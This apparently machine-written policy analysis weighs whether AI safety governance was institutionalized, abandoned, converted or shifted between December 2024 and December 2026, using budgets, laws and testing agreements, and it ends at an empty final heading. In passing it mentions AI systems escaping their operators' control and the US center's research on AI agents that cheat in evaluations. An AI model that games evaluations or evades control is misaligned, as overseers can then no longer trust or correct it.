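# Indicators for judging whether AI safety governance was institutionalized or abandoned after 2024

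## What existed at the end of 2024, and the rival accounts of what followed

AI safety governance consists of the laws, public bodies, agreements and company policies through which governments and companies try to manage severe risks from advanced AI, such as large-scale cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and systems that escape their operators' control. Nearly all of it was created between the autumn of 2023 and the end of 2024. Over the next two years, governments and companies renamed, cut or rewrote parts of it, and governments passed new laws. Close observers disagree about whether AI safety governance was institutionalized or abandoned. The answer depends on the starting point for comparison, and December 2024 is the natural choice because it was the last full month before Donald Trump returned to the US presidency.

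### The inventory in December 2024

In November 2023 the UK government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 29 signatories, including China, endorsed a declaration on identifying AI risks together. The government then founded the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) describes the institute as the world's first state-backed body for evaluating the safety of advanced models, and the only well-resourced one. The institute tested models for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and for their ability to manipulate people.

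The US center was smaller and was part of NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. No statute defined its duties. In November 2024 the two offices joined counterparts from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore in a new International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) to cooperate on the science of testing.

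The US government had also placed some obligations on companies through President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which a president could withdraw. The order required developers to share safety test results with the government and to address related chemical, biological, nuclear and cybersecurity risks, according to the news site Context.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies also promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Many frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have since published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The first testing agreements with the US government came on 29 August 2024, as Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding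 that gave the US center access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

The last item, the EU AI Act, had been in force since 1 August 2024, but its first prohibitions applied only from February 2025, its duties for makers of general-purpose models from August 2025, and most of the rest later.

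Only two of these arrangements had legal force over developers. One was a presidential order, and the other had barely begun to apply. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, goes further, arguing that the vast majority of efforts described as AI safety were voluntary and industry-led from the start, with companies such as Scale AI helping to set the tests. Anyone who claims that AI safety governance collapsed after 2024 is therefore comparing the present with a baseline made up largely of promises. If governance merely stayed voluntary, that is weak evidence that anything was lost.

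### A timeline to December 2026

- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office and replaces it within the week.
- February 2025: The US and UK decline to sign the Paris summit statement; the UK institute takes its new name.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the US center and drops "safety" from its title.
- 2 August 2025: The EU AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
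- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a law on frontier developers' safety practices.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws and sets up a task force to challenge them in court.
- April 2026: The White House removes the US center's new director four days into the job.
- 5 May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let the US center examine models before release.
- June 2026: Trump invites companies to share models up to 30 days early; officials tell the US center to stop publishing its assessments.
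- 29 September 2026: Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.
- 3 December 2026: The White House and the accord's signatories set its first deadlines.

The May agreements reversed the administration's course. Anthropic had announced that it was holding back a model called Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding critical flaws in software. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) described that announcement as a probable deciding factor in the reversal. It also noted that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had left in March and that the chief of staff and the Treasury secretary had taken over much of the AI policy.

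The September accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are due to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and they "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Congress has yet to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members, and a Democratic rewrite of the FRONTIER Act that would override only less strict state laws. The new majorities take their seats in January.

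### Four readings of the record

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the US center "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined". Transformer is a newsletter on AI policy, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports work on AI safety. Its sources said that the center went on testing frontier models much as it had under Biden, with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. Yet the center played only a peripheral part in the decisions to put export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable and to delay, then approve, OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The center therefore survived but lost influence, and the rival accounts of the period after 2024 differ in how much weight they give to each of those facts.

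The bluntest reading is that governments abandoned AI safety governance, meaning that they stopped carrying it out even if offices or documents remain. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, noted that the repeal of Biden's order had not undone the US center, but judged the center "effectively done for anyway" after reports of planned cuts at NIST. On the same day, Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) extended the claim to the UK and the EU. The argument's strength is that it explains how an office that no statute protects can end through loss of staff and attention, without anyone announcing its closure.

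Meyer's forecast was literally wrong, since the US center was signing new testing agreements about fourteen months later. But later events support its broader point better than the evidence he had. The center's director was removed in April 2026, and Transformer notes that in May the Commerce Department took down its web section on the new agreements without explanation. The duty to share test results was abandoned along with Biden's order, and no federal rule has restored it, but testing continued.

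The opposite reading is that AI safety governance was quietly institutionalized, with enough law, money, staff and routine behind it to outlast the people and governments that began it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) come closest to this reading in the second International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare. They found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements. They also found that most risk management remained voluntary. Their report endorses no policy, so it provides evidence for this reading but does not judge whether it is right.

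Casey Newton makes the better argument in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column from the week of the May 2026 agreements. The administration had mocked the idea of government review before release. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the commerce secretary said when renaming the US center that its old standards would no longer limit innovators. Less than a year after the renaming, the same office was arranging reviews for three more companies. Newton concluded that the industry again faced something very like the Biden arrangement. If so, pre-release review had met the hardest part of the definition by surviving under a government that opposed it. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The main difficulty is that Newton credits the reversal to alarm over one model, and a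 practice revived by a scare may lapse when the scare fades. The case for institutionalization would be stronger if the reviews had continued through a quiet year.

Other observers accept that the offices survived but argue that governments converted them to a different purpose. Rachovitsa identifies that purpose as national security and argues that the UK institute and the US center now focus only on security risks. These come from attackers and malicious users, whereas safety also covers unintended harms to people and society. The evidence includes NIST's instruction to scientists working with the US center to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them. The US also stayed out of the international network's second and third joint testing exercises.

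Official texts support much of this. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the center toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and also assigns it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The same page carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. That month, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told the center to pause its public reports. One assessment is thin evidence, but conversion would produce a center that publishes on Chinese models and not on American ones.

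Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March suggest a slightly different purpose. They list the adoption of AI throughout the US economy first among the center's focus areas, which also include shaping the international environment in favor of American AI. This fits the version of the argument in Carvao (2025), an opinion piece at Harvard's Kennedy School, that the center gave up long-term risk mitigation and public accountability for speed and global competitiveness. National security and industrial promotion are separate purposes, and those who say the center was "converted" do not always specify which they mean.

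Much of the dispute over conversion is about what counts as AI safety. Rachovitsa includes bias, discrimination and effects on society. The mandate still covers weapons and cyberattacks, which the old center was also meant to examine, so someone concerned only with severe risks would see less change. The serious loss for that person would be work on models that behave in unintended ways, and the US center has at least published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. A commentary in Tech Policy Press cautions that the earlier center, the baseline for this comparison, was also a means for the US to assert its dominance, even if its successor does so more openly.

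The remaining account is that AI safety governance shifted, weakening in the US federal government and strengthening in the states, the EU and the companies. The fullest statement of this account is *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, published by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank that takes no institutional positions. *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* acknowledges the federal changes but argues that Europeans who see a full-scale American retreat have overlooked the states. California and New York have similar transparency laws for large developers, and seven other states have introduced related bills. Democrats sponsored the legislation in four of the nine states, Republicans in four, and members of both parties in one. That even split is the analysis's best evidence, because a policy that only one party supports would be easier for the next majority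 to undo.

The analysis also finds more continuity in Washington than the headlines suggested, because the rules for federal agencies' own use of high-impact AI echo Biden-era language and the US has remained a member of the international network. The network has since replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science".

The December 2025 order, however, may discourage new state bills whether or not it survives in court, according to observers quoted in the same analysis. Many legal experts expect challenges arguing that only Congress can override state law. Platformer, citing Axios, reports that Trump officials also pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their bills. Practices that have moved to the states are therefore still vulnerable to federal pressure, and those that have moved to companies, including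 the September accord, rest on commitments that no court can enforce.

These accounts overlap more than their proponents' tone suggests. A person could consistently hold both the conversion and movement accounts, since the first concerns two offices and the second concerns AI safety governance as a whole. The abandonment and institutionalization accounts conflict only when they refer to the same practice. For example, federal reporting duties and state transparency laws are separate practices, so one can be abandoned while the other is institutionalized.

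### Why the same facts serve opposite readings

Most public information about these arrangements concerns their form, such as a new name, a signature, or a change in who reports to whom. The rival accounts are about function, meaning what an office does and whether anyone acts on it. A change of form is usually compatible with several functions, so observers infer the function from what they already believe about the government's motives.

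In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, two former officials said anonymously that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics took this as a sign that politics could decide questions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that the center might alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money than its $10 million a year. The reporting line fits both accounts, because a White House would bring the center closer whether it wanted to silence it or use its expertise. Better evidence would be something expected under only one account, such as the publication of an assessment critical of a large American developer.

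## Deciding in advance what would count as institutionalized or abandoned

The informal reporting line to the White House fits two opposite readings because nobody had said beforehand which one it would count against. An observer can avoid this problem by fixing definitions and predictions before looking at the data. Otherwise, observers tend to stretch "abandoned" to cover whatever a disliked government has done, and "institutionalized" to cover whatever has survived.

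Most of the record is already public in December 2026, so nobody can choose criteria without some knowledge of what happened. It helps to borrow definitions from sociologists and political scientists who had no stake in AI and have argued for decades about how to tell whether an institution has become established. It also helps to make predictions about events that have not happened yet, such as the auditor appointments and board reviews expected under the September accord by the end of January 2027.

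### What it takes to institutionalize a practice

The sociologist Philip Selznick argued in 1957 that an organization becomes an institution when people value it for more than its usefulness in getting a job done. According to AcaWiki's summary of his book *Leadership in administration*, his test was expendability, or whether the participants would discard a structure once it became less efficient. People replace a mere tool when a better one comes along, but they will keep an institution even when doing so disadvantages them.

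Selznick's test is harder to pass than the usual one of whether an office is still open. The Trump administration turned to the US center in May 2026 when it wanted models examined, which shows that the center was useful. But the center passes Selznick's test only if someone gave something up to keep it, for example if the White House accepted an unwelcome finding or members of Congress fought for its budget.

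The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1968), in *Political Order and Political Decay*, defined institutionalization as "the process by which organizations and procedures acquire value and stability". He was mainly concerned with countries that had suffered coups and civil violence after the Second World War, but he meant his four criteria for any organization or procedure:

- Adaptability is the capacity to cope with a changing environment. Huntington measured it roughly by age, which he counted in years, in generations of leaders, and in changes of function survived.
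- Complexity means having many subunits and several purposes, so that the loss of one does not end the whole. He thought a system that depends on one individual the simplest and the least stable.
- Autonomy is the extent to which an organization has interests and values of its own and is not merely the instrument of some social group.
- Coherence is substantial agreement among the members about what the organization covers and how to settle disputes.

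The US center meets these criteria unevenly. It is about three years old but has survived a change of government and two renamings. Its complexity is low, since it is one small office with about $10 million a year inside a standards agency. Its autonomy also looks weak, because officials could tell it in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments. Outsiders can hardly judge its coherence without accounts from the staff.

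Huntington also guessed that organizations grow stronger with each challenge they survive. If an organization has a 50 percent chance of adjusting to its first challenge, its chance might be 75 percent at the second, 87.5 percent at the third and 93.75 percent at the fourth. On those figures, a new office has about a 31 percent chance of getting through all four, while an office that has passed the first has about a 62 percent chance of passing the other three. These numbers are illustrations, and his suggestion that a hundred-year-old organization is perhaps a hundred times likelier than a one-year-old to last another year cannot be literally true, because it would give the younger one a 1 percent chance at best. Still, it is plausible that the first hostile government is the most informative challenge, and the US center has faced one.

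Huntington considered an organization more institutionalized if it had survived a change of function. The YMCA, for example, began as an evangelical mission to young men in industrial cities and prospered by turning to general services when the need for that mission declined. "The organization triumphs over its function", he wrote. This standard is awkward to apply to the present dispute, because it would make the US center's conversion to national security work a sign of strength.

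The paradox comes from judging organizations when the dispute is about practices. An office can thrive after dropping the work critics cared about. The verdict should therefore be about a practice, such as examining a model before release, reporting test results to a government, or publishing a safety framework.

A practice is institutionalized when it is secure enough to outlast its founders, and abandoned when it is no longer carried out. Both are matters of degree, so each needs a cut-off. A reasonable rule is to call a practice abandoned when it is missed on two successive occasions that would normally trigger it, such as major model releases, budget years or reporting deadlines. One missed occasion may be a delay. A fair minimum for institutionalization is that the practice rests on at least two of the four supports (law, money, staff, routine) and has continued through a change of government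 and a year without a public alarm. A stricter observer might require a statute, and either choice is defensible if it is made before counting. Many practices will meet the cut-off for neither institutionalization nor abandonment, and these are accurately described as "surviving but unsecured".

### How arrangements change without anyone abolishing them

Many outcomes fall between institutionalization and abandonment. In the introduction to *Beyond Continuity*, a collection of studies of institutional change in rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen (2005) complained that the existing literature tended to understate change or to code all of it as minor adjustment. Commentary on AI policy can instead overstate change, as with the 2025 forecast that the US center was finished.

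*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) distinguishes four types of change by what happens to the old rule.

Displacement occurs when new rules replace old ones. Trump's replacement of Biden's executive order looks like displacement, but the duty to share test results ended without a replacement, which is repeal.

Layering adds new rules on top of or alongside existing ones, and the additions can eventually change how the original rules work. Conservatives in Europe could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary supplementary ones, hoping the balance would shift toward these over time. The September 2026 accord similarly exists alongside the testing agreements. It may strengthen them, or it may let companies treat an auditor they hire themselves as sufficient.

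Drift occurs when a rule stays the same while outside conditions change its effect, and the people who could update it do nothing. Mahoney and Thelen's example is Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities. Jacob Hacker developed the idea in "Policy Drift", his chapter on American social programs in *Beyond Continuity*. A testing budget that stays flat while the number of companies to be tested grows would be drift.

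Conversion also leaves the formal rule unchanged, but someone exploits its ambiguity to redirect it to new goals. Mahoney and Thelen illustrate conversion with the YMCA, which Huntington held up as a model of adaptability.

Drift and conversion can look identical from outside because in both the text stays the same while the results change. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, objected that research on these types of change lacked clear empirical indicators for telling them apart. The practical test is whether somebody acted. A new mandate, a reassignment of staff or an instruction about which models to assess points to conversion. Inaction alone is better described as drift.

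Mahoney and Thelen also predicted that the type of change depends on how easily defenders of an arrangement can block changes to it and how much discretion it leaves to those who interpret and enforce it.

| | Little discretion in enforcement | Much discretion in enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

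No statute defines the US center's duties, so its defenders can block few changes and the officials who run it have wide discretion. The theory therefore predicts conversion. Biden's order imposed a fairly specific duty that a president could end with one signature, which points to displacement. Only new legislation can amend the EU AI Act, so layering or drift is more likely there. A center without a statute would be open to conversion under any president who disliked its mission, so these predictions do not depend on anyone's opinion of the Trump administration.

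Discretion can also strengthen a weak rule. When the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, a political compromise left it weak, more or less by design. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts interpreted the law broadly. This produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. So a weakly worded state law on AI transparency is poor evidence of abandonment in its first years.

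Sometimes people leave a rule in place but do not follow it. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of this gap, called decoupling, in 1977. They argued that organizations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from daily work so that the two do not interfere with each other. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling in 2012. In policy-practice decoupling, the organization does not carry out its policy. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its goal.

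A company that promises to test for dangerous capabilities and then releases an untested model has a gap between policy and practice. If it runs every promised test but the tests miss the way its models actually cause harm, the gap is between means and ends. Auditors can more easily catch the first gap because they can compare conduct with a written policy. Bromley and Powell expected the second, which they call means-ends decoupling, to spread as outside scrutiny made the first harder to sustain. A clean audit under the accord would therefore be good evidence that companies kept their promises, but much weaker evidence that the promises reduced any risk.

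### A warning from research on welfare cuts

In the 1990s the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, despite their hostility to welfare programs, had cut them far less than people supposed. Green-Pedersen (1999) described Pierson's subject as retrenchment "or the lack of it" in the US and Britain. Others reached similar conclusions from spending data, which suggested that rich democracies had not reduced their commitments. Allan and Scruggs (2004) instead examined the programs themselves, using a new dataset covering 18 countries over about 25 years, and found considerably more evidence of cuts.

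Both findings can be true. Suppose a country pays 1 million unemployed people $800 a month and, after a recession, pays 2 million people $500 a month. Monthly spending has risen by a quarter, from $800 million to $1 billion, while each person's benefit has fallen by more than a third.

Green-Pedersen named this difficulty in *The Dependent Variable Problem within the Study of Welfare State Retrenchment* (2004), which argued that scholars of welfare cuts had not settled on a dependent variable, the thing a study sets out to explain. Béland and Powell pointed out that without some agreement on concepts and measures, it is difficult to tell resilience from retrenchment. More data did not solve the problem. A systematic review published two decades later, *‘Family policy change’ and the dependent variable problem* (2026), still describes it as "a persistent challenge".

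For AI safety governance, budgets correspond to spending, and the tests and reports they fund correspond to benefits. An observer who counts dollars and one who counts models properly examined before release could disagree without either making a mistake. Counts of safety frameworks have the same weakness. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, but that total does not show whether the new versions promise more or less than the old.

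A single agreed measure would be a poor remedy. *Regulation and its metrics* (2025) applied three measurement frameworks to the EU's regulation of credit rating agencies and found that each captured different aspects of the change. It recommends using several, each grounded in a theory of what matters. This works if the observer names the measures in advance, but choosing among them afterwards brings back the dependent variable problem.

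### Grading evidence by how well it separates the readings

Historians and political scientists who study single cases use process tracing, in which they work out what evidence each rival explanation would have left, then look for it. In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera set out four tests for such evidence. They depend on how certain the evidence would be to appear if an explanation were true, and how unlikely it would be to appear if the explanation were false.

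Straw-in-the-wind evidence would be unsurprising whether or not the explanation is true. A hoop test looks for something that must be present if the explanation is true, so failing it counts heavily against the explanation, but passing it adds little support. Smoking-gun evidence would almost never appear unless the explanation were true, so finding it is strong confirmation, while not finding it weakens the explanation only somewhat. Doubly decisive evidence is expected under one explanation and nearly impossible under the other, and researchers seldom find any.

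The likelihood ratio expresses the same idea as a number. For evidence E and two readings R1 and R2,

likelihood ratio = P(E | R1) / P(E | R2)

where P(E | R1) is the probability of seeing E if R1 is true. A ratio near 1 means the evidence hardly separates the readings. Multiplying the odds that an observer gave R1 against R2 beforehand by the ratio gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

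All the probabilities in the following example are invented. The practice is federal testing of models before release. R1 means it is institutionalized, and R2 means it is abandoned. The observer starts by giving each a 50 percent chance.

| Test | Evidence | Probability if institutionalized | Probability if abandoned | Likelihood ratio | Chance of "institutionalized" if seen | Chance if not seen |
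|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The government renames the center | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 45% | 56% |
| Hoop | The center keeps its technical staff | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 70% | 8% |
| Smoking gun | Congress requires the tests by statute and funds them above the baseline | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | Records show tests of every major American model through a year without public alarm | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 98% | 5% |

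The renaming lowers the observer's estimate from 50 to 45 percent, because governments rename offices they mean to keep almost as readily as offices they mean to let die. Starting again from 50 percent, the funded statute raises the estimate to 94 percent, since odds of 15 to 1 are 15 chances in 16. If no statute appears, the ratio is (1 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.02), or about 0.71, and the estimate falls only to 42 percent. Congress often leaves well-established practices without a statute, so the lack of one is weak evidence.

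The result depends most on the small probability in the "abandoned" column. If a government might well pass a law for show after giving up the practice, that probability could be 0.10 instead of 0.02. The ratio then falls from 15 to 3, and the chance of institutionalization ends at 75 percent. Decoupling makes this a serious worry, which evidence that officials had spent the money and run the tests would answer. The starting odds matter less than they seem to. Using the original numbers, a skeptic who began at 20 percent would reach about 79 percent on seeing the statute, and would barely change that estimate on hearing of the renaming.

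Much of the evidence that commentators cite would sit near the top of such a table. Reports in early 2025 of planned cuts at NIST were straw-in-the-wind evidence, since agencies often escape the cuts that officials plan for them. The instruction to scientists to remove "AI safety" from their expected skills is somewhat stronger evidence for conversion, but an official trying to protect the same work under a safer name could also have issued it. The May 2026 agreements make it hard to argue that the government had abandoned testing agreements, though they may not show how long the practice will last.

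### What each reading predicts

Comparing the readings' predictions shows which indicators can tell the readings apart. The "shifted" reading is that AI safety governance moved from the US federal government to the states, the EU and the companies.

| Indicator | Abandoned | Institutionalized | Converted | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets and staff of public bodies | Spending and technical staff fall below the baseline, and vacancies stay open | Funding holds through a change of government, and work continues as people leave | Money holds or grows, but new jobs and projects go to security or trade | Federal resources shrink or stagnate while state and EU resources grow |
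| Laws | Governments repeal duties or never enforce them | Binding duties apply, and an enforcer uses them | Duties survive but cover attackers, foreign models or competitiveness | States and the EU add duties while Congress adds none |
| Company safety frameworks | Companies delete commitments or miss them without explanation | Revisions keep or tighten commitments, and outsiders check them | Commitments on cyberattacks and weapons grow as others shrink | Companies rewrite frameworks to meet state and EU requirements |
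| Pre-deployment testing | Agreements lapse, or companies release models untested | Tests accompany each major release, and some findings change a release | Tests concentrate on security risks, and published results on foreign models | Foreign institutes or private evaluators do what the US center once did |
| Research output and funding | Output and grants fall across public and private funders | Several funders commit money for years ahead | Papers and grants move toward security topics | Work moves from government to companies, universities and foundations |

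Some outcomes would leave similar evidence. The federal budget would shrink under either abandonment or a shift, so an observer has to look at the states and the EU to tell them apart. A growing budget fits both institutionalization and conversion, and distinguishing them requires checking what the new staff do.

The conversion reading, on which safety offices became security offices, most needs a test defined in advance, because almost any work on AI can be described as security work. Its proponents should name something that a converted office would stop doing. Research on models that behave in ways nobody intended is a good candidate, since it concerns severe risks but involves no attacker. If the US center dropped this research while keeping its budget, that would be strong evidence of conversion. The center's published work on AI agents that cheat in evaluations is modest evidence against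 it.

If AI safety governance has been institutionalized, the companies will name their auditors by the accord's coming deadlines and outsiders will learn something about the findings. If compliance is decoupled, the companies will name auditors but outsiders will not learn what they find. Unexplained missed deadlines would suggest abandonment, though under the two-occasion rule a single missed deadline would not be enough to settle it.

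### Choosing the baseline

Whether a program counts as "cut" or "expanded" can depend on the date chosen for comparison. For example, a hypothetical testing office might have had no budget in 2022, a peak of $20 million a year in early 2024, $12 million by December 2024 and $14 million in 2026. Its 2026 budget is $14 million higher than in 2022, 30 percent below the peak and about 17 percent above the December 2024 level.

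The verdict on the real record also depends on the starting date. Before 2023 there were no institutes, testing agreements or frontier-specific laws, so almost everything that exists in December 2026 counts as growth. Compared with the peak of 2023–24, which produced the Bletchley declaration and federal reporting duties, governance has declined, and the US and UK have refused to sign the Paris statement. Compared with December 2024, the result is mixed. The federal reporting duties are gone, but the number of companies with testing agreements with the US center has risen from two to five, and duties in the EU AI Act that were then only scheduled now apply.

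The right baseline depends on the question. An observer can compare with the years before 2023 to see whether the burst of activity had any lasting effect, or with the peak to see whether governments kept their promises. Most of the dispute is about what changed under Trump, and December 2024 suits that question.

A December 2024 baseline has weaknesses. It follows a burst of new institutions, so later comparisons will tend to show decline even if activity has only returned to ordinary levels. The date also means little in Britain, where the government had changed in July 2024. A further problem is whether to include duties that had been adopted but did not yet apply, as was the case for most of those in the EU AI Act. If the baseline includes them, every postponement counts as a loss. If it includes only duties in force, a duty that starts late still counts as a gain. Including them is fairer,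 because companies and regulators were already preparing for them.

Comparing against a fixed baseline can't reveal drift, because the level doesn't change under drift, so an observer needs a ratio. If the US center had already had its $10 million a year in 2024, when two companies had signed agreements, it would have had $5 million per company. With five companies it has $2 million per company, a fall of 60 percent without any budget cut. The denominator is hard to choose, because a count of companies doesn't reflect how many models each one releases or how much more work it takes to test a more capable model.

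## Reading institute budgets and headcounts

Congress gave the US center $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so the flat funding began under Biden and continued under Trump.

Yet people also quote $11 million, $15 million, $20 million, $28 million and $100 million for the same office. Most of these figures describe different stages of public funding, so they don't conflict. Only the later stages show that a government has committed itself.

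### From a request to money spent

The process in Washington starts with a request, in which the president proposes amounts to Congress. Congress may also pass an authorization, a law that sets up a program and often names a maximum sum for it but provides no money. Money comes from an appropriation, which gives an agency legal permission to commit a given amount. The agency then hires people and signs contracts. The final accounts show how much it spent, a total that British officials call the outturn.

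A budget request is weak evidence of commitment, because a president can ask for a sum knowing that Congress will change it. An appropriation is stronger evidence, since legislators must choose one program over another. Actual spending also shows that the agency found people to hire and work for them to do.

The recent budget of NIST, the center's parent agency, shows how misleading a request can be. The White House asked for $831.9 million for NIST in fiscal 2026. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reported in March that Congress enacted $1,847.1 million. But $663.2 million of that was earmarks, money that members of Congress directed to particular outside projects and buildings. Without earmarks, NIST's budget rose about 2 percent from the year before, from $1,157.0 million to $1,183.9 million, while the part that pays for its laboratories fell by $13.3 million. The same budget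 can therefore be reported as a proposed cut, a large increase, or a small decline in research, depending on which stage of the process and which budget line is cited.

An appropriation can set a maximum rather than a minimum. Congress's statement accompanying the 2026 law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for the center. NIST must therefore spend at least $55 million on AI research, but the wording allows it to give the center less than $10 million. Congress added some protection by requiring agencies to submit spending plans within 45 days and to get the committees' consent before cutting any program the statement lists. Those plans, and the record of what the center then spent, are better evidence than the $10 million figure.

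### The US center's several budgets

The amounts in circulation for the center fit together once each has its stage beside it.

| Annual amount | What it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10M | Appropriation | Granted for fiscal 2026; a temporary law continues roughly that level |
| $5M | Half of a two-year federal loan | Covered fiscal 2025 and 2026 only |
| $20M | Authorization | In a bill that a House committee approved in June |
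| $28M | Request for fiscal 2027 | Congress has not settled it |
| $100M | Proposed authorization | In a discussion draft |
| $26M to $84M | Outside estimate of need | Not public money |

The loan accounts for the difference between $10 million and $15 million a year. It came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that finances technology projects at other agencies, and totaled $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that the fund approved the loan before the center was renamed in June 2025, and for a narrower purpose than the center's present duties. The loan is therefore poor evidence of what the Trump administration wanted. It has also run out, so unless another source replaced it, the center's funding fell by a third in October 2026, from $15 million to $10 million a year, although no one voted to cut it.

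The $20 million and $100 million figures come from attempts to write the center into law. Transformer reports that the House Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million on what an introduced bill could allot to the center, and the amount in the bill was raised to that ceiling. Accounts differ on why attempts to go higher failed. FedScoop reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the center would need. Transformer's sources said a procedural rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. In both accounts, the bill stays at $20 million, which is less than the administration requested for 2027.

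Support for more funding crosses party lines. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have voted for the $100 million, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a letter asking appropriators to increase the funding (ARI 2026). Its more than two dozen signatories included the software company Workday and a software trade association. An office with supporters in both parties is harder to close. But Selznick's test requires supporters to give up something for the center, and nobody had to do that to make these statements.

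### A growing center inside a shrinking request

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise the center's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million and to cut NIST's total funding from $1,847.1 million to $854.0 million. Gates and Szakal give both sets of figures in their June update, and each side of the argument can cite one set as support.

The fall in the total is 54 percent, but two-thirds of it is earmarks, which presidents' requests for NIST do not usually include. The remaining $329.9 million, a cut of 28 percent, breaks down as follows:

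- $175.0 million is the whole of a program that helps small manufacturers.
- $114.7 million comes from the laboratories.
- $40.2 million comes from the upkeep of buildings.

The cut that matters most for AI safety governance is the reduction of about 14 percent in laboratory funding. If that line includes the center's money, the center's funding would grow 2.5-fold while funding for everything else in the laboratories fell by about 16 percent. The center's share of laboratory funding would rise from 1.3 percent to 3.8 percent.

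The $28 million request is good evidence about the administration's intentions, because an administration trying to abandon the center would be unlikely to protect it in this way. Like the proposed 2026 cut to NIST, it is weak evidence about funding, because Congress may ignore it. Anyone who dismissed that cut as only a proposal has the same reason to be cautious about the request.

The planned uses of the money are also consistent with the center having been converted to security and trade work. NIST lists faster adoption of American AI around the world first, followed by tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysis of Chinese models. A $17 million increase would therefore show that the government valued the office, but not that it valued the office's original work.

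NIST gives the request as $28.0 million, an $11.0 million base plus a $17.0 million increase. IFP gives it as $27 million, with the same base and a $16 million increase. NIST's base is also slightly above the $10 million that Congress named. NIST's own figures are the better ones to use for the request, and neither difference changes the conclusion.

### Where the 2027 appropriation stands

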